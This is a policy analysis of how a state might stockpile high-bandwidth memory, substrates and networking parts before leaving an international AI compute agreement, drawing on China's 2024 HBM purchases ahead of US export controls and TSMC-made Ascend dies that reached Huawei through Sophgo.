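# Stockpiling memory, substrates and networking parts before leaving an AI agreement

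## Breakout from an AI agreement and the parts between a wafer and a cluster

An international agreement to limit AI computing would cap the processing power its parties may use to train AI systems and subject the training hardware to inspection. A party planning to leave could first stockpile the memory, circuit boards and networking equipment that turn processor silicon into a working AI cluster. After leaving, it would have to wait only for whatever it had not stored. How much time this saves depends on how factories build AI chips and which components can be stored.

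No agreement of this kind is in force. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. One of the most detailed proposals for an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary. No government has adopted the draft, and it says that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online version of the text, adds that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international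 law. The draft is still a useful example of what negotiators might write and what they might leave out.

### What an agreement would restrict, and what leaving means

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible AI agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how states develop and deploy AI. Breakout is mainly a problem for regulation, which sets limits that a party could exceed. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

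The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs above 10²² FLOP would require approval and monitoring. To make these limits checkable, the draft would also require any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection.

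Scher and colleagues based that threshold on a calculation. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 16,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 18 hours and 10²⁵ in roughly a week. About 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Large clusters lose some efficiency, so real runs would take longer, but a state with a big enough cluster could still finish a prohibited run before most diplomatic processes had started. Getting the cluster would take longer than the run itself.

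The MIRI draft would let a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period, the party would have to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build prohibited systems after it leaves. It would also have to send abroad or disable its large chip clusters and its "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The draft gives advanced chipmaking equipment as the example of these assets.

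A state that fully obeyed this clause would have little left to break out with. Stockpiles matter if a state stops obeying partway, if negotiators settle for a more lenient exit clause than MIRI's, or if the list of assets to remove omits some stockpiled parts. Scher and colleagues concede that exit clauses can be weak, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

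### Breakout time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that inspectors can estimate this time from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants, and use the estimate to decide how often to visit.

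They doubt that the method carries over neatly to AI, because nobody can predict well what a given amount of computing will yield. The MIRI draft has the same problem. Its notes describe breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and measure breakout time up to the moment of success, which no inspector could date. A narrower definition is more practical for judging hardware. Breakout here means building the prohibited AI computing capacity, openly or secretly, after a state leaves or breaks an agreement. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out, or from withdrawal where stated, to a working cluster of a given size. An assessor can count accelerators, memory and megawatts without forecasting what the resulting AI systems could do.

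Breakout time is how long the other parties have to notice a breakout, argue about it and act. Under the MIRI draft, a party that receives a complaint would acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Challenge inspections might follow, then trade restrictions and sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The exchange of letters and the inspections could fit into weeks. Sanctions work more slowly, so a breakout time of a year leaves room for pressure, while one of two months would leave the others choosing between force and acceptance. A stockpile that saves three months therefore matters much more when breakout would otherwise take four months than when it would take a year, because the remaining month would leave little time for sanctions to work.

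A state could break out fastest by expelling the inspectors and using its existing accelerators, which the MIRI draft allows to keep running under monitoring. This would require no stockpiled parts. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for a more permissive design. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties instead scrapped the chips and their supply chain. They address the risk partly by gathering the chips into a limited number of known sites, which other parties can watch and, if necessary, disable. A stockpile of parts would let the state add capacity later, using accelerators that were never registered and are perhaps at unknown sites.

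### From finished wafer to running cluster

A chip factory, or fab, produces wafers, which are silicon discs that each carry many copies of the same circuit. A wafer of large AI processors holds a few dozen copies. Technicians test each copy electrically with fine probes and record which ones work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.

A bare die cannot do useful AI work because it has nowhere to store the enormous tables of numbers that make up an AI model. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores them. Memory makers build HBM by stacking several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and running thousands of vertical connections through them. Each stack sits millimetres from the processor and feeds it data far faster than memory elsewhere in the server could. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung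 and Micron, produce HBM, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements. Scher and colleagues qualify all such counts by noting that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one accelerator. In the usual design, a packaging plant sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate. The substrate is a layered board inside the package that connects the silicon's microscopic contacts to the more widely spaced contacts on the server's circuit board. The plant then adds a lid and tests the package. Failed packages are expensive because a bad joint can ruin good silicon. If the packaging yield, the share of started packages that work, is 80 per cent, a plant with memory for 100,000 accelerators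 will make 80,000 working ones.

A server maker then mounts the accelerators on boards and adds ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Cables, optical transceivers and switches connect the servers. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much higher bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. They suggest low-bandwidth cabling as a way to let a data centre run existing AI models while keeping it from training new ones. A state that had stored accelerators but no fast network would therefore have a cluster suited to running existing models, which the agreement permits, rather than to training new ones.

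Installation needs a building with electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten equate about 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts, so a cluster ten times that size would draw roughly 100 megawatts. The last step is start-up, when engineers install software, run the machines under load, replace the accelerators and cables that fail, and keep adjusting until thousands of processors can work on a single job without stalling.

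| Step | What the state must have in hand | Can it store this? | Work still to do after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and cutting | Wafers; test tooling specific to the die | Yes, as wafers or as tested dies | Operate the testers and saws |
| Joining dies and HBM | HBM stacks, interposers, substrates | Yes, in dry and clean conditions | Run the packaging line, absorb its failures |
| Server assembly | Boards, ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling parts | Yes | Assemble and test servers |
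| Networking | Switch chips, network cards, transceivers, cables | Yes, though newer generations overtake them | Lay cables, configure the network |
| Installation | Transformers, generators, cooling plant | The equipment, yes; a large power supply, no | Connect the site and fit the racks |
| Start-up | Spare accelerators, cables and transceivers | Yes | Find faults, replace parts, tune software |

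The right-hand column lists what a state cannot stockpile: packaging capacity, trained staff, electrical power and start-up work. A state can prepare these early, by building a larger packaging plant than it needs or a power connection ahead of demand, but big industrial sites are harder to explain away than stored parts.

The cluster can start only when the last part or step it needs is ready. Stockpiling anything other than this limiting input does not bring the date forward. Suppose a state's fabs yield working dies for 10,000 accelerators a month, but its packaging plants can finish only 6,000. A large stockpile of HBM would then leave output at 6,000. If the plants could finish 10,000 but received enough new memory for only 2,000, the stockpile would add 8,000 accelerators a month until it ran out. Most such cases depend on the difference between a stock, which is already in the warehouse,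 and a flow, which arrives each month.

Packaging may well be the tighter constraint for a state cut off from foreign suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the type of packaging that frontier accelerators use, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Construction can also determine when a cluster is ready. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site. A state that had stockpiled every part but prepared no site would still face a similar wait.

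### Why store parts and not finished accelerators

Stockpiling finished accelerators allows a faster breakout than stockpiling parts, because the chips have already been tested, cut and packaged. A state that stores parts instead most likely does so because it expects them to attract less attention.

Proposals for AI agreements focus mostly on finished chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict exports of state-of-the-art AI chips to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production. Their comparison has no category for component inventories, but its broad categories group many separate measures, and a component rule could fall under one of them.

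Under the MIRI draft, parties would register the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster, along with the connections between them. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and would treat broken ones as working until inspectors certified their destruction. These rules all apply to chips, which the draft measures by processing speed. Memory stacks perform no operations per second, so a warehouse full of them would count as zero H100-equivalents.

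On a plain reading, the draft's definitions support the same conclusion. The draft defines an "AI chip" as an integrated circuit designed primarily for AI computations. A processor die probably meets that definition even before packaging, which makes loose dies the riskiest part to hide. HBM stores data and does not compute, so it looks more like a non-AI "advanced computer chip," and Article VI does not restrict trade in those between parties. The definition of "AI hardware" includes networking equipment, but the duties to register and to give notice of transfers do not cover switches in a warehouse. Negotiators could close these gaps in the technical annexes, which Scher and colleagues left unwritten.

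A stockpile of parts can also have an innocent explanation. Makers of ordinary processors use similar substrates, and every data centre buys switches and transceivers. HBM has a narrower market, mostly AI accelerators and some scientific computing, but packaging plants could still keep it in stock under an agreement that let accelerator production continue. An inspector who found six months' supply would have to decide whether the plant manager was being cautious or the government was preparing to leave the agreement.

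A serious objection to this reasoning is that Article VI of the MIRI draft would monitor the production of parts as well as finished chips. Monitoring would cover the fabrication of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. The accompanying notes recommend HBM production as one of the places to start, and MIRI's summary also identifies it as a bottleneck. The draft also forbids parties to salvage components from scrapped chips without permission. Because there are so few memory makers and packaging plants, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that parties could halt production if monitoring failed.

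The objection is strong for HBM made while an agreement is in force. Monitors at three companies could know how many stacks left the factory, and a buyer with far more memory than accelerators would have to explain the excess. The objection is weaker for memory that a state acquired before the agreement began, as Chinese firms reportedly did before the US export controls of December 2024. It also does not settle the matter of substrates and networking parts, which the list of production steps to monitor does not mention. Inspectors would need to know what the buyer still has as well as what factories shipped.

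MIRI worries more about a country building chip production capacity before leaving an agreement than about it stockpiling chips. In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues write that it would be "especially concerning" if a country joined, built up an AI chip supply chain and then withdrew. They reason that accelerators typically last only a few years, whereas the capacity to make them keeps producing for many. The draft therefore treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, and the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent to each transfer of equipment. The council could also limit annual production of AI chips, to keep parties from stockpiling in a way that would let them reach superintelligence sooner after withdrawing.

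Extending that worry to parts is a small inference, because a limit on finished accelerators does not by itself limit purchases of their parts. Suppose a state may make 100,000 accelerators a year, each with eight stacks of memory, but buys enough memory each year for 150,000. After two years it has complied with its production limit and holds 800,000 spare stacks, enough memory for another 100,000 accelerators once it leaves the agreement.

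## Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls

During 2024, Chinese technology companies bought millions of stacks of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea while the US government prepared to ban the trade. By one estimate, China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for more than a million of Huawei's best accelerators of the time. The buyers were preparing for export controls and had no AI agreement to leave, so any lesson for a treaty is an inference. However, a state planning to withdraw from an agreement might likewise stockpile parts before it expects to lose access to them.

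### From early 2024 to the compliance date

Reuters published the first detailed account, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), on 6 August 2024, while the buying was still going on. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early in the year because they expected US restrictions. One source said that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Other buyers included Tencent and satellite makers. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the newest type, HBM3E. According to one source, Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend accelerators.

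Samsung was almost the only firm that could have supplied HBM to Chinese buyers. Micron had stopped selling it to China in 2023. SK Hynix had sold all its output for 2024 and nearly all for 2025, and American AI companies had booked most of what Samsung's rivals could make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says Samsung still had memory to offer because it had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators. It sold to Chinese customers instead, and they passed the stacks on to Huawei.

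About a week before the August article, Reuters had reported that Washington planned to publish new controls that month, including limits on HBM. The controls did not appear until December, so buyers knew roughly what was coming for four months. They may have known earlier. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, count nine months of US government signals before the rule, which would put the first signals around March 2024, close to when purchases began to rise.

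The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with its controls on high-bandwidth memory until 31 December. The bureau, which runs US export controls, wrote that the later compliance dates would give companies time to classify their products and prepare. New guidance on warning signs of diversion and a clarification about software keys applied at once because the bureau thought they needed no such delay.

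Suppliers could keep shipping HBM to China without the new licence for four weeks, and everyone knew when this period would end. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks in that time.

### Which memory the rule covered

Accounts of the rule differ on whether it covered HBM2E, the type that Chinese firms had mostly been buying. It did. The rule sorts memory by "memory bandwidth density", which is the amount of data a stack can move each second divided by the area it covers:

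memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export HBM to China if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and it presumes it will refuse licences to Chinese companies. The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold. It chose bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Negotiators who wanted a treaty to cover memory would also have to prevent this workaround.

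The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a different threshold, 3.3, in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* and concludes that China could still buy HBM2, the generation before HBM2E. It cites an analyst at a trade publication for this. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* does give 3.3 as the limit, but says the writer did not know what stack areas the calculation used.

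The number 3.3 comes from another part of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which lets some exporters ship without a licence if the density is below 3.3. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the chip, ship directly to the packaging plant, and generally make sure that the finished chip stays below the performance limits for AI accelerators. CSIS mistook the exception's limit for the control's threshold, but it was nearly right about the practical result, since some older HBM could still go to China for other uses.

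Patel and colleagues understate the rule's reach even more when they describe it as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, because it covers HBM2E too. Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, imply that each of the eight HBM2E stacks in a Huawei Ascend 910C delivers about 400 gigabytes per second. At that bandwidth, a stack would have to cover 200 square millimetres to escape the control and more than 121 to qualify for the exception, but HBM stacks cover only roughly 100.

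### How many stacks China obtained

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks to China directly, including 7 million during the grace period, and that other suppliers and indirect shipments brought the total to 13 million. Grunewald and Akula give the same total but attribute all of it to Samsung. They write that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks before the rule, and that Chinese firms bought another 7 million during the grace period.

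| Estimate (millions of stacks) | Samsung, outside the grace period | Samsung, grace period | Other suppliers and indirect shipments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 4.4 (by subtraction) | 7 | 1.6 (by subtraction) | 13 |
| Grunewald and Akula | 6 | 7 | none given | 13 |

These are probably two versions of one estimate. The 6 million figure is exactly SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million minus 7 million. Grunewald and Akula also give the same number as SemiAnalysis for the accelerators the stock could supply, and they rely on SemiAnalysis elsewhere in their article. Most likely, they credited the whole total to Samsung, including the 1.6 million stacks that SemiAnalysis traced to others. An assessor who needs a figure for Samsung alone should use 11.4 million, and should not treat the second article as confirmation of the first.

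Other evidence supports the outline of this account but not the quantities. Yang and colleagues identified the stockpiling, the seller and the type of memory a year before SemiAnalysis published its estimate. In December 2024, CSIS also named Samsung as Huawei's main source of HBM. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. But Yang and colleagues' sources said the stockpile's size was hard to estimate, and the 30 per cent share of revenue comes from one anonymous person and covers the months before the largest purchases. The 13 million figure, and the 7 million included in it, come from SemiAnalysis alone. SemiAnalysis openly argues for stricter controls on HBM, as do Grunewald and Akula, so neither source is neutral, though that doesn't prove either is wrong.

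The most striking figure, 7 million stacks, is also the least certain. Patel and colleagues first assign it to the "1-month gap" before enforcement, but a few lines later they write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". Samsung was sending about 240,000 stacks a day if the shipments all fell within the four weeks, or 2.3 million a month if they were spread over a quarter. Either rate would be a large jump from the 400,000 a month that results from spreading Samsung's other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the first eleven months of 2024.

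No memory factory could have raised its output seventeenfold in December, because wafers spend months on the production line. If the estimate is even roughly right, Samsung must have shipped mainly from finished inventory, or from stacks it had begun making well before the announcement. An inspector who watched only the buyer's warehouses in the months before the cut-off would have seen a modest stockpile, while the seller held several million stacks ready to ship. Any estimate of how large a stockpile could become by the date of a treaty ban should therefore include suppliers' inventories.

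The price would not have slowed the buyers much either. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or more than $140 each. At that price, the memory for one 910C cost a little over $1,100.

### What the stock was worth in accelerators

Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. Both Patel and colleagues and Grunewald and Akula give this number. It leaves out packaging losses. At a packaging yield of 75 per cent, which also appears in estimates of what Huawei's TSMC-made dies were worth, the stock supplies about 1.2 million accelerators:

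13,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.75 ≈ 1,220,000

More than 3 million stacks would be scrapped with the missing 400,000 packages. Grunewald and Akula apply a 70 per cent yield when they forecast Chinese production for 2026, but make no allowance for yield losses when they convert the stockpile into accelerators. At the same yield, the stockpile would make about 1.14 million accelerators. CSIS wrote in late 2024 that a state-of-the-art AI data centre might hold 100,000 Nvidia processors. By count alone, the stored memory would have equipped eleven or twelve sites of that size, though with weaker chips.

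By the same calculation, the seven million stacks bought during the grace period are enough for about 656,000 accelerators at a 75 per cent yield. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 units of the 910C in 2025. On their figures, Chinese buyers acquired about a year's supply of memory for Huawei's leading product in four weeks.

Two conditions could lower these totals. Every 910C also needs two processor dies, so using all the memory would take more than 3 million dies. And Huawei may never have controlled the whole stock. Patel and colleagues describe customers passing their memory to Huawei, but Yang and colleagues found buyers ranging from Tencent to satellite makers, some of whom presumably wanted the memory for themselves. The national total is therefore an upper limit on what any one firm could use. But a government leaving an agreement might requisition the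 rest, which would make the national total the better guide.

### Why old memory does not fit new accelerators

HBM comes in generations, and a processor die works only with the memory it was designed for. Circuits along the die's edge exchange signals with the memory stacks. The designer fixes these circuits' voltage, timing and layout before manufacturing begins, and positions the interposer's wiring to meet the contacts on the stack. HBM2E divides its 1,024 data lines into eight channels and HBM3 divides them into sixteen, so a die built for one does not work with the other. Switching requires a new die layout, a new interposer and new testing, which usually takes well over a year.

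This generation lock limited how the Chinese stockpile could be used. According to Epoch AI, the Samsung memory was largely HBM2E in stacks of eight DRAM dies, and it does not suit the Ascend 950DT, the more capable accelerator that Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of 2026. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Each stack in the 910C holds 16 gigabytes and provides about 0.4 terabytes per second, so matching the 950DT would take ten stacks. The 950DT's processor dies are also much smaller than the 910C's, leaving less edge for memory.

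The stockpiled memory remained useful for Huawei's older accelerator, the 910C, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to put what remains into more of them. Each 910C needs two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the 950 series uses two of about 400, so every accelerator that uses the old memory requires about two-thirds more processor silicon. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect, which is a serious drawback for SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, because its yields are already poor.

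Because of generation lock, a state planning to leave an agreement could use stored memory only with a matching die. It could store the dies too, keep an old design in production while it held the memory, or, if it planned far enough ahead, give a new processor the older interface. None of these options is difficult for a government that expects to break out in two or three years. They become less attractive over a decade, as accelerators built from the stock fall further behind those used in other countries.

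### Chinese memory after the ban

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that China would exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of that year, and that Huawei would then depend on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

Five months later Grunewald and Akula published a much higher forecast, which they call highly uncertain. They expected Chinese firms to make about 7 million "dies" of HBM in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. One stack contains several dies, but their arithmetic works only if each "die" is a complete stack. At eight stacks per accelerator and a 70 per cent packaging yield, 7 million stacks would make 612,500 accelerators. Patel and colleagues did not allow for packaging losses. With the same 70 per cent yield,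 their 2 million stacks would make 175,000 accelerators, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of three and a half.

Huawei's plans were reportedly closer to the high figure. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that the company intended to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. That would take 4.8 million memory stacks even without losses. But a production target is weak evidence about memory supply, and Huawei may have meant to meet part of the target from storage.

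Reports from autumn 2026 support the low forecast. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concluded in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E reportedly worked, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's memory performed more like the older HBM3. A packaging plant under construction in Shanghai would handle about 30,000 units a month. That is enough for 45,000 eight-stack accelerators a year before losses if a unit means one stack, and many times more if it means a wafer.

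With production in this state, 7 million stacks in 2026 looks out of reach, and even 2 million looks optimistic. Epoch AI is less pessimistic. Its median estimate is that CXMT and XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. This is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware, which found no confirmed production at XMC. Better evidence may not come soon, because Huawei does not disclose who makes its memory and, according to Tom's Hardware, most of what is known about Chinese HBM comes from anonymous reporting.

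Prices also suggest scarcity. Citing three anonymous sources, Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The sources blamed the cost of HBM, for which Chinese chipmakers were paying several times as much as buyers elsewhere.

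In November, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) relayed an article by The Information, a technology news site, saying that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Stan had not verified the report, which also relies largely on anonymous sources. Samsung and SK Hynix said that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

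A supplier with millions of usable stacks in storage would have little reason to ask its customers to buy their own, so the request is consistent with a stockpile that was nearly gone or did not suit the newer chips. The price rises are harder to interpret because HBM was short worldwide in 2026, and Chinese prices would probably have risen even if the warehouses had been half full. An inspector could treat such prices as a reason to look more closely at a country's memory supply, but could not use them to determine how much it still held.

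### How long the stock lasted

Estimates of when the stock ran out differ by about a year. Patel and colleagues expected it to be gone by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used much of it in 2025 and models the rest as running out during 2026. Smugglers have continued to bring some foreign HBM into China since the ban, but nobody has established how much. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stock and the memory smuggled in 2025 could together support about 430,000 more 910Cs, or 3.4 million stacks before packaging losses.

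The stock may have run out later, even on Patel and colleagues' own numbers. At a 75 per cent yield, the 653,000 910Cs that they expected in 2025 would have used about 7 million stacks. The other 6 million had to cover Huawei's production in 2024, its smaller accelerators and every other Chinese buyer. Those uses could have taken all 6 million by December 2025 or left a few million for 2026. Huawei may also have built fewer accelerators than SemiAnalysis expected. According to the Bloomberg report, the 600,000 910Cs planned for 2026 were roughly double the output of 2025, which implies that Huawei built only about 300,000 in the earlier year. Those would have used a little over 3 million stacks, and the stock would have lasted much longer.

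Patel and colleagues also expected Huawei's total output to collapse once the foreign memory was gone, from 805,000 accelerators in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. This seems not to have happened, since Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, and it notes that The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number. Half of these are the Ascend 950PR, for which Huawei seems to have avoided the shortage by using different memory. Huawei describes this memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that needs bandwidth least, when the system reads a user's request before answering.

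An assessor who had treated the HBM stock as a cap on all Chinese accelerators would therefore have been very wrong. The stock was a more reliable guide to the number of accelerators with fast memory, which are more useful for training. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 of these, more than half of which depend on the old stockpile and the HBM smuggled in 2025.

How long a stock of memory lasts also depends on how fast fabs can supply dies to go with it. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made about 1.2 million accelerators in 2025 and more than 5 million in 2026. The 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.2 million accelerators after packaging losses, would have lasted roughly a year at the 2025 rate and three months at the rate forecast for 2026. A state breaking out of an agreement would want to use its memory as quickly as its fabs and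 packaging plants allowed. At the 2026 rate, it would have all 1.2 million accelerators within three months, after which its new supply of memory would limit production.

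## TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary

Memory stacks are useless without processor dies, and Huawei got most of its early dies from TSMC, even though US rules barred TSMC from serving it. TSMC made between two and three million Ascend dies on orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, and they ended up with Huawei. These dies kept Huawei's accelerator business going in 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still struggling to make the same design in quantity.

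### From the 2020 cut-off to the teardown

TSMC used to supply Huawei legally. It made the first Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre chip that Huawei launched in mid-2019, before Nvidia sold any AI chip of that generation, according to Allen's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. The US government put Huawei on a trade restriction list in 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020. The tighter rules applied to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because the factories use American equipment. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

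Huawei regained access to TSMC-made dies through Sophgo. In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company. He wrote that Huawei had obtained "millions" of Ascend dies through it in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Department of Commerce, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Anonymous sources in a Reuters article reprinted by Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), said the die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the department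 ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei.

If Moolenaar's dates are right, TechInsights found the die roughly nine to 21 months after the first deliveries. The orders came even earlier, because wafers take months to produce. Huawei may have escaped notice for so long partly because it had a plausible domestic supplier. SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, according to Allen's earlier CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Anyone who saw an Ascend 910B on the market could reasonably assume SMIC had made it.

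Sophgo and TSMC deny wrongdoing. In October 2024 Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Reuters could not reach it in April 2025. After the first press reports, TSMC said it had "a robust and comprehensive export system" for compliance (Taipei Times, 2024). In its annual report for 2024, TSMC confirmed that it had told US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of customer chip might have reached a restricted company. It added that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses its chips. An unnamed Taiwanese official told the *New York Times* that the chips had "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

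Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, a US policy institute, told Reuters that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, given the risk of diversion. His criticism is compatible with TSMC's defence, because a foundry has the complete layout before it makes the first wafer, even if it doesn't know where the dies go after delivery.

### The US investigation

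The Department of Commerce can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke its rules. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could therefore face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The department had taken no public action by then, and TSMC said it was cooperating.

A week later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in another SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which overstated what Reuters had found. As of November 2026, neither the department nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge, a settlement or a fine. In February 2026, though, the department announced a penalty of about $252 million, again twice the value of the transactions, for equipment that the American company Applied Materials had shipped to SMIC through South Korea, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. The TSMC case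 may still be open, or the department may have dropped it quietly.

### Two million dies or three

Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies, and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS did not name the officials or explain how they knew. They may have seen TSMC's records, since TSMC was answering official requests for documents, but that is a guess.

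SemiAnalysis puts the number higher, at more than 2.9 million, based on its own production data, which outsiders cannot easily check. Heim's figure is nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei". The two estimates may be independent, but neither Heim nor SemiAnalysis has shown that publicly. The lower figure, "more than 2 million", is a minimum, so it is consistent with both. An assessor could reasonably use 2.9 million as the central estimate and 2 million as the cautious one.

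Patel, Nishball and Xie value the wafers at about $500 million. This is half of the $1 billion fine that Reuters had reported eight days earlier, and the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales. The match is weak confirmation because SemiAnalysis may have worked backwards from the fine, or both figures may come from the same people.

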